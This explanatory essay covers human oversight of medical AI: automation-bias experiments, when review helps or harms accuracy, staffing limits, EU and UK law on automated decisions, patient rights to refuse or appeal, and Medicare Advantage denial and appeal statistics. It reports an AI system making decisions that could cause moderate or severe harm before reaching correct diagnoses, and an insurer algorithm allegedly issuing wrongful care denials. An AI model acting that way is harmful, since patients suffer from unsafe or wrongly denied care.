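Jia and colleagues describe the two usual arrangements. In one, the doctor examines the case alone, then sees the AI's result and makes a final decision. In the other, the doctor sees the result from the start. Some programs save more time by having doctors read only the cases that the software flags.

| | Doctor decides first | Doctor sees the result from the start | Doctor reads only flagged cases |
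|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases the doctor reads** | All | All | Flagged cases |
| **Forms an opinion without the AI** | Yes | No | No |
| **Can cancel a false alarm** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Can catch a wrong all-clear** | Yes | Yes, if she still looks closely | No |
| **Time needed** | Most | Less | Least |

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden used a version of the first arrangement. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that each radiologist read the images without the software's marks, then looked again with any marks showing. In the trial's first results, AI-supported screening found 244 cancers and standard screening found 203. The reading workload still fell by almost half, because most mammograms needed one reading instead of two.

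The radiologists' first look was not completely independent of the AI, because the AI's score had already determined whether one or two of them would read the mammogram. A radiologist who knew that a colleague was reading the same mammogram could infer that the score was high.

If doctors record their opinion before seeing the AI's result, a hospital can count how often they change their minds afterward and how often the change is right. If doctors see the result from the start, nobody can know what they would have thought without it.

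Showing reviewers the AI's result from the start can also lead them to read only the flagged cases. Conti and colleagues give the example of a radiologist in a busy screening session who quickly signs off a mammogram as normal because the software has marked nothing on it. She misses a small tumor that the software also missed, but the hospital's records still list every image as read by a radiologist.

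### Experiments in which the AI was wrong

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82 and 46 percent, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

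Inaccurate advice from a human may mislead doctors as badly as inaccurate advice from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whatever the label. A second doctor is therefore a better check if she forms her opinion before hearing the first one's.

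#### Treating patients who can't breathe

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave written cases to 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each case described a real hospital patient with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each cause is treated differently. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it.

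One group saw all of the software's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model "defers to you". The table gives results only for these potentially harmful predictions, so it doesn't show how much the correct ones helped.

| | Treatment decisions that were correct | Needed treatments that patients did not get | Unneeded treatments that patients got |
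|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| **Prediction shown** | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| **Prediction hidden** | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Seeing a wrong prediction lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. Hiding it prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the software showed no prediction for a condition such as heart failure, some clinicians took this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Clinicians who had used such tools before were hardly affected by missing predictions, but they were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

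#### Counting tumor cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 microscope images. The experts did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. The AI made them more accurate overall. But in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after the AI gave wrong advice. Reviews of other medical specialties have found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

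Researchers can measure how far a person moves toward advice with the formula

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent, the AI estimates 60 percent and she settles on 50, she has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, so she gave its advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, but family doctors in an earlier study of cancer risk gave an AI's advice a weight of 0.54. Using a related statistical method, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own.

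Averaging their own estimate with the AI's is often sensible for experts, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either. It does harm when the AI is far off, since the expert then moves halfway to a bad answer. Under time pressure, the experts gave the AI more weight. They didn't accept wrong advice more often, but when they accepted it, their estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

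#### Talking to simulated patients

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients with deliberately difficult cases. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62 percent without it.

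When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it 56 percent of the time in consultations where they could see the assistant, and 39 percent of the time in consultations where it ran hidden in the background. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which could be chance in a study this small. An experiment that counts every agreement with a wrong AI as automation bias will exaggerate the problem, because some cases mislead both people and software.

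One author works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors who worked without it were also not allowed to look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a clinic.

#### Why the results differ so much

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which doctors trained to use AI could choose to consult a chatbot's advice. One group's advice was free of errors, and the other's contained some. Patel, who writes the newsletter AI-Rx, reports that the first group scored 84.9 percent and the second about 14 points lower. The first group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may come from that advice raising its score instead of errors lowering the second group's.

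In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgment and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. As specialists looking at skin images, the dermatologists had more to check the advice against.

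The lowest figure comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. In 32 observations, or 0.6 percent, they were less accurate after seeing the AI's result. Only 12 of these met the study's strict definition of adopting an AI error.

This figure is compatible with much higher figures elsewhere because it is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If an AI is wrong in 4 percent of cases and misleads the doctor in 15 percent of those, it misleads the doctor in 0.6 percent of all cases. The 0.6 percent is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but review exists to catch the AI's errors, so the 15 percent is more relevant to a patient with a wrong result.

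According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Few of these experiments took place during real care. Chen and colleagues cite one deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation despite whatever review took place.

The choice of reviewer is also difficult. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that detects collapsed lungs, points out that junior doctors gain the most from correct alerts but are the easiest to mislead. A hospital that assigns its least experienced doctors to check the AI because they are paid the least is relying on the doctors least likely to catch its mistakes.

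### When AI alone does better than AI with a doctor

Human review can also make a result worse, because a doctor who can correct the AI's mistakes can also overturn its correct answers. A more accurate AI gives more correct answers that a doctor could overturn.

Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right by itself, u the share of those correct results that the doctor overturns, and c the share of wrong results that she corrects. Together they are right in

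a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

of cases. This is better than the AI alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than au. With an AI that is right in 95 percent of cases, c must be more than 19 times u. Suppose the doctor corrects half of the wrong results, which is better than most reviewers managed in the experiments with wrong advice, but also overturns a tenth of the correct ones. Out of 100 cases, she repairs 2.5 and spoils 9.5, and accuracy drops from 95 to 88 percent. With an AI that is right in only 70 percent of cases, the same doctor would raise accuracy to 78 percent.

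In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot improved physicians' reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial. Fifty physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, and half of them could use the chatbot. The physicians with the chatbot had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who used only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians who could use it gained almost none of that advantage.

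Supporters of automation conclude that keeping a doctor in every decision reassures patients but gives some of them a worse diagnosis. They also argue that review takes time the doctor could spend on patients the software can't help, and that nobody would insist on adding a new drug with this record to every treatment.

Some researchers therefore want to give each case to either the AI or a doctor, but not both. In one such system, described by Jia and colleagues, the AI decides alone when its confidence is high, and a doctor decides alone otherwise. Another system reports mammograms by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, and sends the rest to radiologists without showing them its prediction. It warns the radiologists only if they miss something it detected with high confidence. This improved sensitivity by 2.6 percent and specificity by 1.0 percent compared with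 radiologists working without AI. Improving one of these measures usually lowers the other.

Jia and colleagues think confidence alone is a poor basis for dividing cases between AI and doctors. AI systems are often confident when they are wrong, especially about images unlike those they learned from. The researchers would also consider how serious the result is, the patient's history, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the doctors. For example, if an AI often misses one type of prostate cancer, a pathologist should read the samples likely to contain it.

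Separating the roles doesn't guarantee that doctors will decide as they would have without AI. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which no hospital could do. Even so, clinicians withheld needed treatments more often when they knew the software had given no prediction, though they still saw its other predictions for the same patient. In an earlier study of image review in wildlife conservation, people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Complete separation may therefore work better than partial separation.

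### What these comparisons count as correct

Whether AI does better alone depends on the task. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the relevant facts were already written down, so neither the doctor nor the chatbot had to get them by talking to a patient. The trial also doesn't show whether the doctors rejected good answers or failed to ask the chatbot good questions. If they asked poor questions, better training or a better interface might help without removing the doctors.

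In other tasks, combining people with AI has improved results. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist with AI found more cancers than AI alone would have. In the diagnosis study that Berz cites, groups that combined people and AI systems did best. Human review helps most when the doctor and the software tend to make different mistakes and the doctor can tell which of them is wrong.

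Accuracy also depends on who decides the right answer. A biopsy can settle whether a woman has breast cancer. But several physicians used medical charts to determine why Jabbour and colleagues' patients had respiratory failure, and three family doctors judged whether diagnoses in the Spanish consultations matched a prepared answer. If an AI outperforms doctors by a standard that other doctors set, it may only be agreeing with those doctors more often.

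Doctors disagree even more about harm than about diagnosis. Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds whether the same 50 AI errors carried a moderate or severe risk for the patient. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any single figure for how often an AI makes unsafe decisions, or how often a reviewer prevents them, leaves out much of this disagreement.

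The AI system GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 92 percent of Chen and colleagues' hospital cases. In 35 percent of those successful cases, it had made at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, such as leaving out an urgent treatment. A comparison based only on final diagnoses would still count these cases as successes.

None of these studies measured whether decisions matched what patients wanted. Suppose the software correctly predicts that Piet will develop Alzheimer's. His doctor knows that he would rather keep his garden than move unless his risk reaches 50 percent. Because the risk is 31 percent, she cancels the move. A study that checked predictions against later diagnoses would record that she had overturned a correct result, even though her decision was right by Piet's own threshold.

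Some errors are also worse than others. If a radiologist recalls ten healthy women whom the software had cleared and one woman with a cancer it had missed, she introduces ten errors and corrects one. This lowers the screening program's accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, but many women would want her to do it. A patient's own threshold, H/(H + B), accounts for the difference by weighing the harm of acting needlessly (H) against the benefit of acting in time (B).

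The argument for leaving doctors out is strongest for narrow factual questions that a later test can settle, such as whether an image shows a tumor. It is much weaker for deciding what to do about the answer, because an AI that reads scans better than any radiologist may still have no information about whether the patient wants to hear the result.

### Too few people to check every result

Even a good reviewer can't correct an AI's mistake in a case she never sees. Executives from three American health systems discussed this problem at a conference in April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist and the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, said that people are terrible at watching over algorithms, so relying on human oversight for safety is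 not sustainable. He added that "there are not enough humans". Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care thought that having humans review every AI output was not feasible and not always necessary. In his view, doctors increasingly trust AI and won't check every summary it writes.

These are the opinions of people who run hospital technology departments. None of them gave figures, but rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose the hypothetical Alzheimer's program screens 100,000 people a year instead of 1,000, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing the 26,000 people the software flags would take about 4,300 hours a year, which is full-time work for nearly three doctors. Reviewing the 74,000 people it clears would take more than seven additional doctors.

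A program with a limited budget will probably review only the people the software flags. That protects some of the 18,000 people it wrongly flags but none of the 2,000 it wrongly clears. The program could instead hire three doctors to review everyone, but they would have only two and a half minutes per person, which is too little for a proper review.

Review also takes staff time that is needed for follow-up care. Adusumalli pointed out that a patient whom software flags for heart disease needs an ultrasound and then an appointment, and may wait a long time for both. At Jefferson Health, also in Philadelphia, staff built a program that searches the past year's MRI scans for possible neurological conditions so the hospital can call patients back. Luis Taveras, Jefferson's chief digital officer, said the team was too small for the number of patients the program found. Pfeffer recommends working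 out how many more specialists a program will require before introducing it.

A shortage of reviewers can make an AI result binding even if it is officially advisory. If the reviewer has a three-month backlog and the software sends out appointments after one month, the result takes effect before anyone has looked at it. A program could prevent this by delaying action until the review is finished, but people who are ill would then have to wait too. It could also start with the decisions that would be hardest to undo if wrong, such as moving a patient out of their home, and let patients cancel memory clinic appointments by phone.

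### How the public reacts when AI is involved in harm

Hospitals have another reason to keep doctors involved. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, npj Digital Public Health) reports two experiments, the first of which compared reactions to a patient's injury when the cause involved AI, a human doctor or both. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and said they were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when the same injury involved only a doctor, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. One of the school's professors co-wrote the research.

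The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI had worked together. In one version, the AI did the main task and the doctor provided only limited oversight. In another, the AI produced a result and the doctor reviewed it or built on it. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's findings. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less in the third version and said they were less likely to complain.

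People may act differently after a real injury than they say they would in an experiment. The results also concern blame, not safety, because participants reacted to a description of the doctor's role and could not know whether she would have caught the error. Choi, Kim and colleagues suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration with doctors. A hospital could follow this advice by giving its doctors more time with each case or, much more cheaply, by only rewriting its leaflets.

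The preference for an active doctor is still reasonable. Someone who hears that a doctor made her own assessment can expect that she looked at the patient's images and could have disagreed with the AI. If the hospital rushed her or did not allow her to depart from the score, it misled the patient about this protection.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law will require human oversight of many medical AI systems, but it does not require a doctor to check every result. Article 14 of the AI Act obliges companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people in charge must be able to do the following:

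- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its results correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse a result
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 requires organizations that use the software, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

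These rules cover much of what a reviewer needs, and they would be hard to reconcile with a hospital policy that forbids all doctors from reversing a score. But neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have for each case or protects her from being penalized for disagreeing, though a court might decide that "support" includes both. The trial of AI-trained physicians also suggests that telling radiologists about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, does little by itself.

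The articles do not specify whether a person has to see a result before it takes effect. A company whose software clears mammograms could argue that radiologists oversee it effectively if they audit a sample and can switch it off. Such an audit would help few of the women the software wrongly cleared. Chen and colleagues warn that organizations often satisfy oversight rules by giving someone the power to accept or reject an output, the kind of feedback that worked worst in their experiment.

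The duties have not yet taken effect. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new starting dates, December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, such as DERM and Oxipit's X-ray software. A device already on sale by then will generally have to comply only once its maker significantly changes the design.

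The earlier date applies to uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, including sorting emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public health care, and assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance. An insurer that used its own AI to price Hanna's life insurance would have to comply eight months before the maker of the software that predicted her Alzheimer's.

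## Refusal, second opinions and appeals

A program that doesn't have the resources to review every result carefully could still review the ones that patients question. Thomas Ploug, a philosopher at Aalborg University in Denmark, and Søren Holm, a doctor and philosopher at the University of Manchester, have proposed that patients should have the right to refuse diagnosis by AI, ask for an explanation, contest the result and get a second opinion. European and American laws already include parts of these rights, but few of those laws deal with screening.

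### Refusing AI

*The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) explains that the right to refuse would let patients insist that a physician diagnose them and plan their treatment. The right would not cover every machine with AI in it. A woman who used it could still have her mammogram on modern equipment, but radiologists would read the images without a risk score.

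Ploug and Holm defend the right to refuse AI mainly on political grounds. Some people worry about what society will become if machines take over medical judgment, and refusing AI lets them act on that worry as citizens. The worry must be rational, and people must be able to defend it with reasons others could accept.

Iñigo de Miguel Beriain, of the University of the Basque Country, agrees in *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) that the right should exist but rejects this defense of it. He objects that a hospital could apply the test of rationality only by judging each patient's ideology or religion. He would base the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism, so a patient who believes that only a person should judge her body would not have to convince anyone. This fits the ordinary law of consent better, since a competent patient can refuse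 even an amputation for a bad reason.

De Miguel would limit the right to refuse AI in three situations: when a refusal would oblige a doctor to harm the patient unnecessarily or give futile treatment, when the right would cost too much, and when it would deprive other patients of adequate care. A hospital free to decide what is too much could use the cost limit to deny the right altogether. In breast screening, at least, refusals would cost little as long as they were rare. If 2 percent of 100,000 women refused AI and two radiologists spent a minute each on their mammograms, the extra reading would take about 67 hours a year. If half of the women refused, it would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about one full-time radiologist.

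Refusing AI may also mean worse care. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening found a larger share of cancers with AI support than without it. If a woman with cancer chooses screening without AI, it is therefore somewhat less likely to find the cancer. She is entitled to take that risk, but someone should tell her about it first.

A patient who refuses AI screening may also have to wait longer if the clinic uses software to check most suspicious moles and keeps only a few dermatologists for everyone else. Even if the clinic does not intend the delay as a penalty, a patient with a changing mole will feel the same pressure to accept the AI. A right to refuse is therefore worth little unless the clinic keeps enough doctors to see the patients who refuse.

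Ploug and Holm similarly argue that as AI improves, patients will give up more by refusing it and may end up consenting out of habit. Refusal also does nothing to correct the software, which goes on making the same mistake with the next patient. They conclude that patients need a right that lets them use AI and still protect themselves from its errors.

### Explaining and contesting a result

A patient can't contest a result effectively without knowing something about how the program reached it. Ploug and Holm think patients need four kinds of information: what data the system used, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the software and the staff. This information doesn't fully explain why a person got a particular score, but if Piet learns that his memory test counted toward his 31 percent, he can point out that he had a fever when he took it.

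Ploug and Holm argue that if software performs better than physicians, patients should have a right to be offered its diagnosis even when doctors can't explain its reasoning. The opportunity to contest the diagnosis and have another person or system check it would then protect the patient.

According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, Ploug and other colleagues have since also proposed a right to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without the person's consent. This would cover a program that looked for signs of depression in people's public posts, where there would be no appointment at which to refuse.

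### A second opinion from another AI

Ploug and Holm base their argument for a second opinion on the claim that people have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased decisions, and a second opinion protects them better than refusal because they keep the benefits of the software. Patients should therefore have a right to one unless there are compelling reasons against it. The health service would have to provide the second opinion, not just allow patients to seek one themselves.

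Doctors also make mistakes, but Ploug and Holm argue that a patient can ask a doctor to think again, and the doctor may notice the error. Software that isn't being updated will give the same answer whenever it gets the same data. Ploug and Holm also expect doctors who work with AI to defer to it and gradually lose the skill to check it, which would make the treating doctor a weaker safeguard.

Ploug and Holm think the second opinion could come from another AI, as long as it is wholly independent of the first. This would be cheaper than a physician's time, and perhaps more accurate if AI comes to outperform physicians. Some patients would trust a doctor more, so Ploug and Holm suggest offering a choice for now, but they accept that the evidence may eventually favor offering only the AI.

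They do not say what makes two systems independent, and the value of the right depends heavily on the answer. In the invented Alzheimer's program, the software flags 260 people, of whom 80 will develop the disease. Suppose all 260 get a second opinion from another program that also has a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent. The table shows what they would learn, depending on how closely the two programs' errors are correlated.

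| Correlation between errors | Flagged again | Risk if flagged again | Cleared | Risk if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (unrelated)** | 100 | 64% | 160 | 10% |
| **0.5** | 180 | 40% | 80 | 10% |
| **1 (identical)** | 260 | 31% | 0 | – |

Els wants to move if her risk is above 20 percent, and Piet if his is above 50. If the errors in the two opinions are unrelated, a second flag puts the risk at 64 percent, so both should move, while a second opinion without a flag puts it at 10 percent, so neither should. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a second flag puts Piet's risk at 40 percent, which is below his threshold. If the errors are identical, the second opinion gives no information, though a patient who hears the same answer twice will probably find it more convincing.

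Two companies' programs can easily make the same errors. They may have learned from the same public collection of scans, or from the diagnoses of doctors who made the same mistakes. A hospital therefore can't assume that the programs' errors are independent just because different companies sell them. It would need to test both programs on the same patients and count how often both are wrong about the same patient.

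A screening program also needs a rule for disagreements. If patients may keep asking until an AI clears them, a person who will develop Alzheimer's has a 67 percent chance of being cleared by at least one of five independent AI programs. Ploug and Holm's right to another opinion doesn't settle what to do when two opinions conflict. A patient who is free to refuse the next step can decide for herself. If the result binds her, or if she wants a test that the first result denied her, a person with authority over the screening program has to decide.

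### When a score counts as a decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

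Most medical AI seems to fall outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox because the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their legal claim to an explanation. A hospital could avoid Article 22 by having a doctor sign every result.

The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA,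 which could, would claim to have decided nothing.

SCHUFA was about credit, so applying it to screening is an inference. A hospital draws strongly on the score if it recalls everyone who scores 5 or more, but not if a radiologist studies the images of a woman who scores 7 and often disagrees with the software. Between these two cases, a court would need evidence of what staff actually do. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A hospital's records of overrides could provide similar evidence, though a low override rate might also mean that the software is usually right.

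The effect on the patient must also be significant. A letter inviting her for more imaging may not be enough, since she can decline. A result that closes her case and denies her further tests is closer to a refused loan. A forced move to a care home would clearly qualify.

If Article 22 applies, its rules for health data require the program to have either the patient's explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains suitable safeguards. Hanna's consent form would not be explicit enough, because its line about digital analysis is vague. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when organizations may rely on automated decisions.

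In a second ruling, from February 2025, the EU court considered the case of an Austrian whom a phone company had refused a contract of 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. It may help to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. Piet could likewise be told what his score would have been with a normal result on the memory test.

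### The gap in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organization uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so the right still applies when a doctor has signed off on it.

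Ankolekar expects many medical AI systems to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, often because they are medical devices. But the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the act's list of high-risk uses, which includes pricing life and health insurance but leaves out most medical devices. Someone could therefore ask an insurer to explain a premium based on predicted Alzheimer's, but Article 86 would not require the hospital whose scanner software made the prediction to explain it.

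The article was due to apply from August 2026. But the EU has postponed the main rules for the listed uses until December 2027, so it isn't clear how much the article could help a patient before then.

### Britain's reform and American insurance rules

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organizations can now make automated decisions about people more freely, provided they inform the person and offer a way to comment, contest the decision and get human intervention. The old restrictions largely remain for health data.

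The British act also defines a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. A doctor's involvement would probably not count as meaningful if the doctor saw only that Piet's score of 31 was above a threshold of 25 and confirmed the decision. The government can issue regulations on what counts, which could close this loophole or widen it.

American rules focus on insurers. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. In an example that closely resembles the nH Predict dispute, CMS said an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care but may not end payment based on that prediction alone. CMS later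 proposed further rules on AI but decided in April 2025 not to adopt them.

Several states go further. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since July 2026, an Arizona law has required an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent judgment. However, state laws mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans because federal law takes precedence. Most of the Lokken plaintiffs' claims failed for the same reason.

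These rules all concern refusals to pay. If a hospital's software misses a Californian's cancer, the rules do not help her, because no insurer has denied her anything.

### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Nobody seems to publish statistics on appeals against screening results, but insurers must count appeals against their own decisions. Medicare Advantage plans often require prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. In 2024 these plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials and left the other 3.6 million unchallenged. Of the appeals, 80.7 percent at least partly succeeded.

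The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found an even larger contrast for nursing facilities. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. People appealed 18 percent of denials and won 95 percent of those appeals. They won 97 percent when naviHealth had issued the denial. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, disputes the report, according to an article by Patrick Connole.

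KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for two other types of care. The last column of this table is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All services, 2024** | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| **Skilled nursing facility** | 18% | 95% | 17% |
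| **Inpatient rehabilitation** | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| **Long-term care hospital** | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| **Lokken complaint (alleged)** | 0.2% | Over 90% | 0.2% |

Among the three types of care, people win appeals more often where fewer of them appeal, which may be because only those with strong cases do so. Three types of care are too few to establish the pattern, especially since insurers deny 65 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals and only 12 percent for nursing facilities. But appeals reverse a similar share of all denials in each type, even though the share of appeals that succeed ranges from 36 to 95 percent.

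A more recent figure looks lower. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that people won 67 percent of Medicare Advantage appeals in 2025. That figure covers only the largest insurers and excludes urgent requests, so it doesn't prove that appeals became harder to win.

The figures in the last row come from the Lokken plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), and much of the reporting on the case repeats them. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew only about 0.2 percent of policyholders would appeal. They take that figure from a KFF study of a different market, the private plans that people buy under the Affordable Care Act. They also allege "upon information and belief", without citing a source, that over 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed, and infer that nH Predict has an error rate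 of 90 percent. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations and adds that the 90 percent figure seems to concern the whole market, not just the company's own plans.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and q the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects an error and every unsuccessful one was rightly denied, the share of all denials that were wrong is

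ar + (1 − a)q.

Appeals data show the share of denials that patients appeal and the share of those appeals that succeed, but not the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. With the KFF figures for 2024, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 9 percent, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98 percent, if all of them were wrong. With the plaintiffs' figures, the range is 0.2 to nearly 100 percent. The 90 percent figure in the complaint is therefore almost no evidence about the denials of the 99.8 percent of patients who allegedly didn't appeal.

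Finding the error rate requires checking a random sample of all denials. The inspector general once did this for 15 large insurers, using denials from one week in June 2019. Dinerstein (2026) notes in *The AIgorithm That Said No* that 13 percent of the prior authorization denials were wrong because they met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, people appealed 7.5 percent of denials and won more than 80 percent of the time. If these figures describe similar cases, successful appeals account for about 6 of the 13 percentage points, and only about 8 percent of the unappealed denials were wrong.

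An error rate of 13 percent is much lower than the reversal rate suggests, but still serious. More than half of the wrongly denied patients in this calculation never appealed, so an appeals system can work well for patients who appeal and still leave most wrongful denials uncorrected.

A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. A doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. KFF suggests that an insurer might also give in to avoid the next stage, where an independent body reviews the case and a ruling against the insurer can hurt its quality rating. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Missing documents alone can't easily explain a rate that high. It suggests either that the first reviews were poor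 or that the company did not think its denials were worth defending.

Some denied care may have had little value. Dinerstein describes a study in which nH Predict reduced post-acute care by 13 percent, mainly by shortening long stays, without an increase in deaths or hospital readmissions. This is the best evidence in the program's favor, though death and readmission rates don't show whether patients lost physical abilities, such as climbing stairs.

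### Medicare's experiment with AI review

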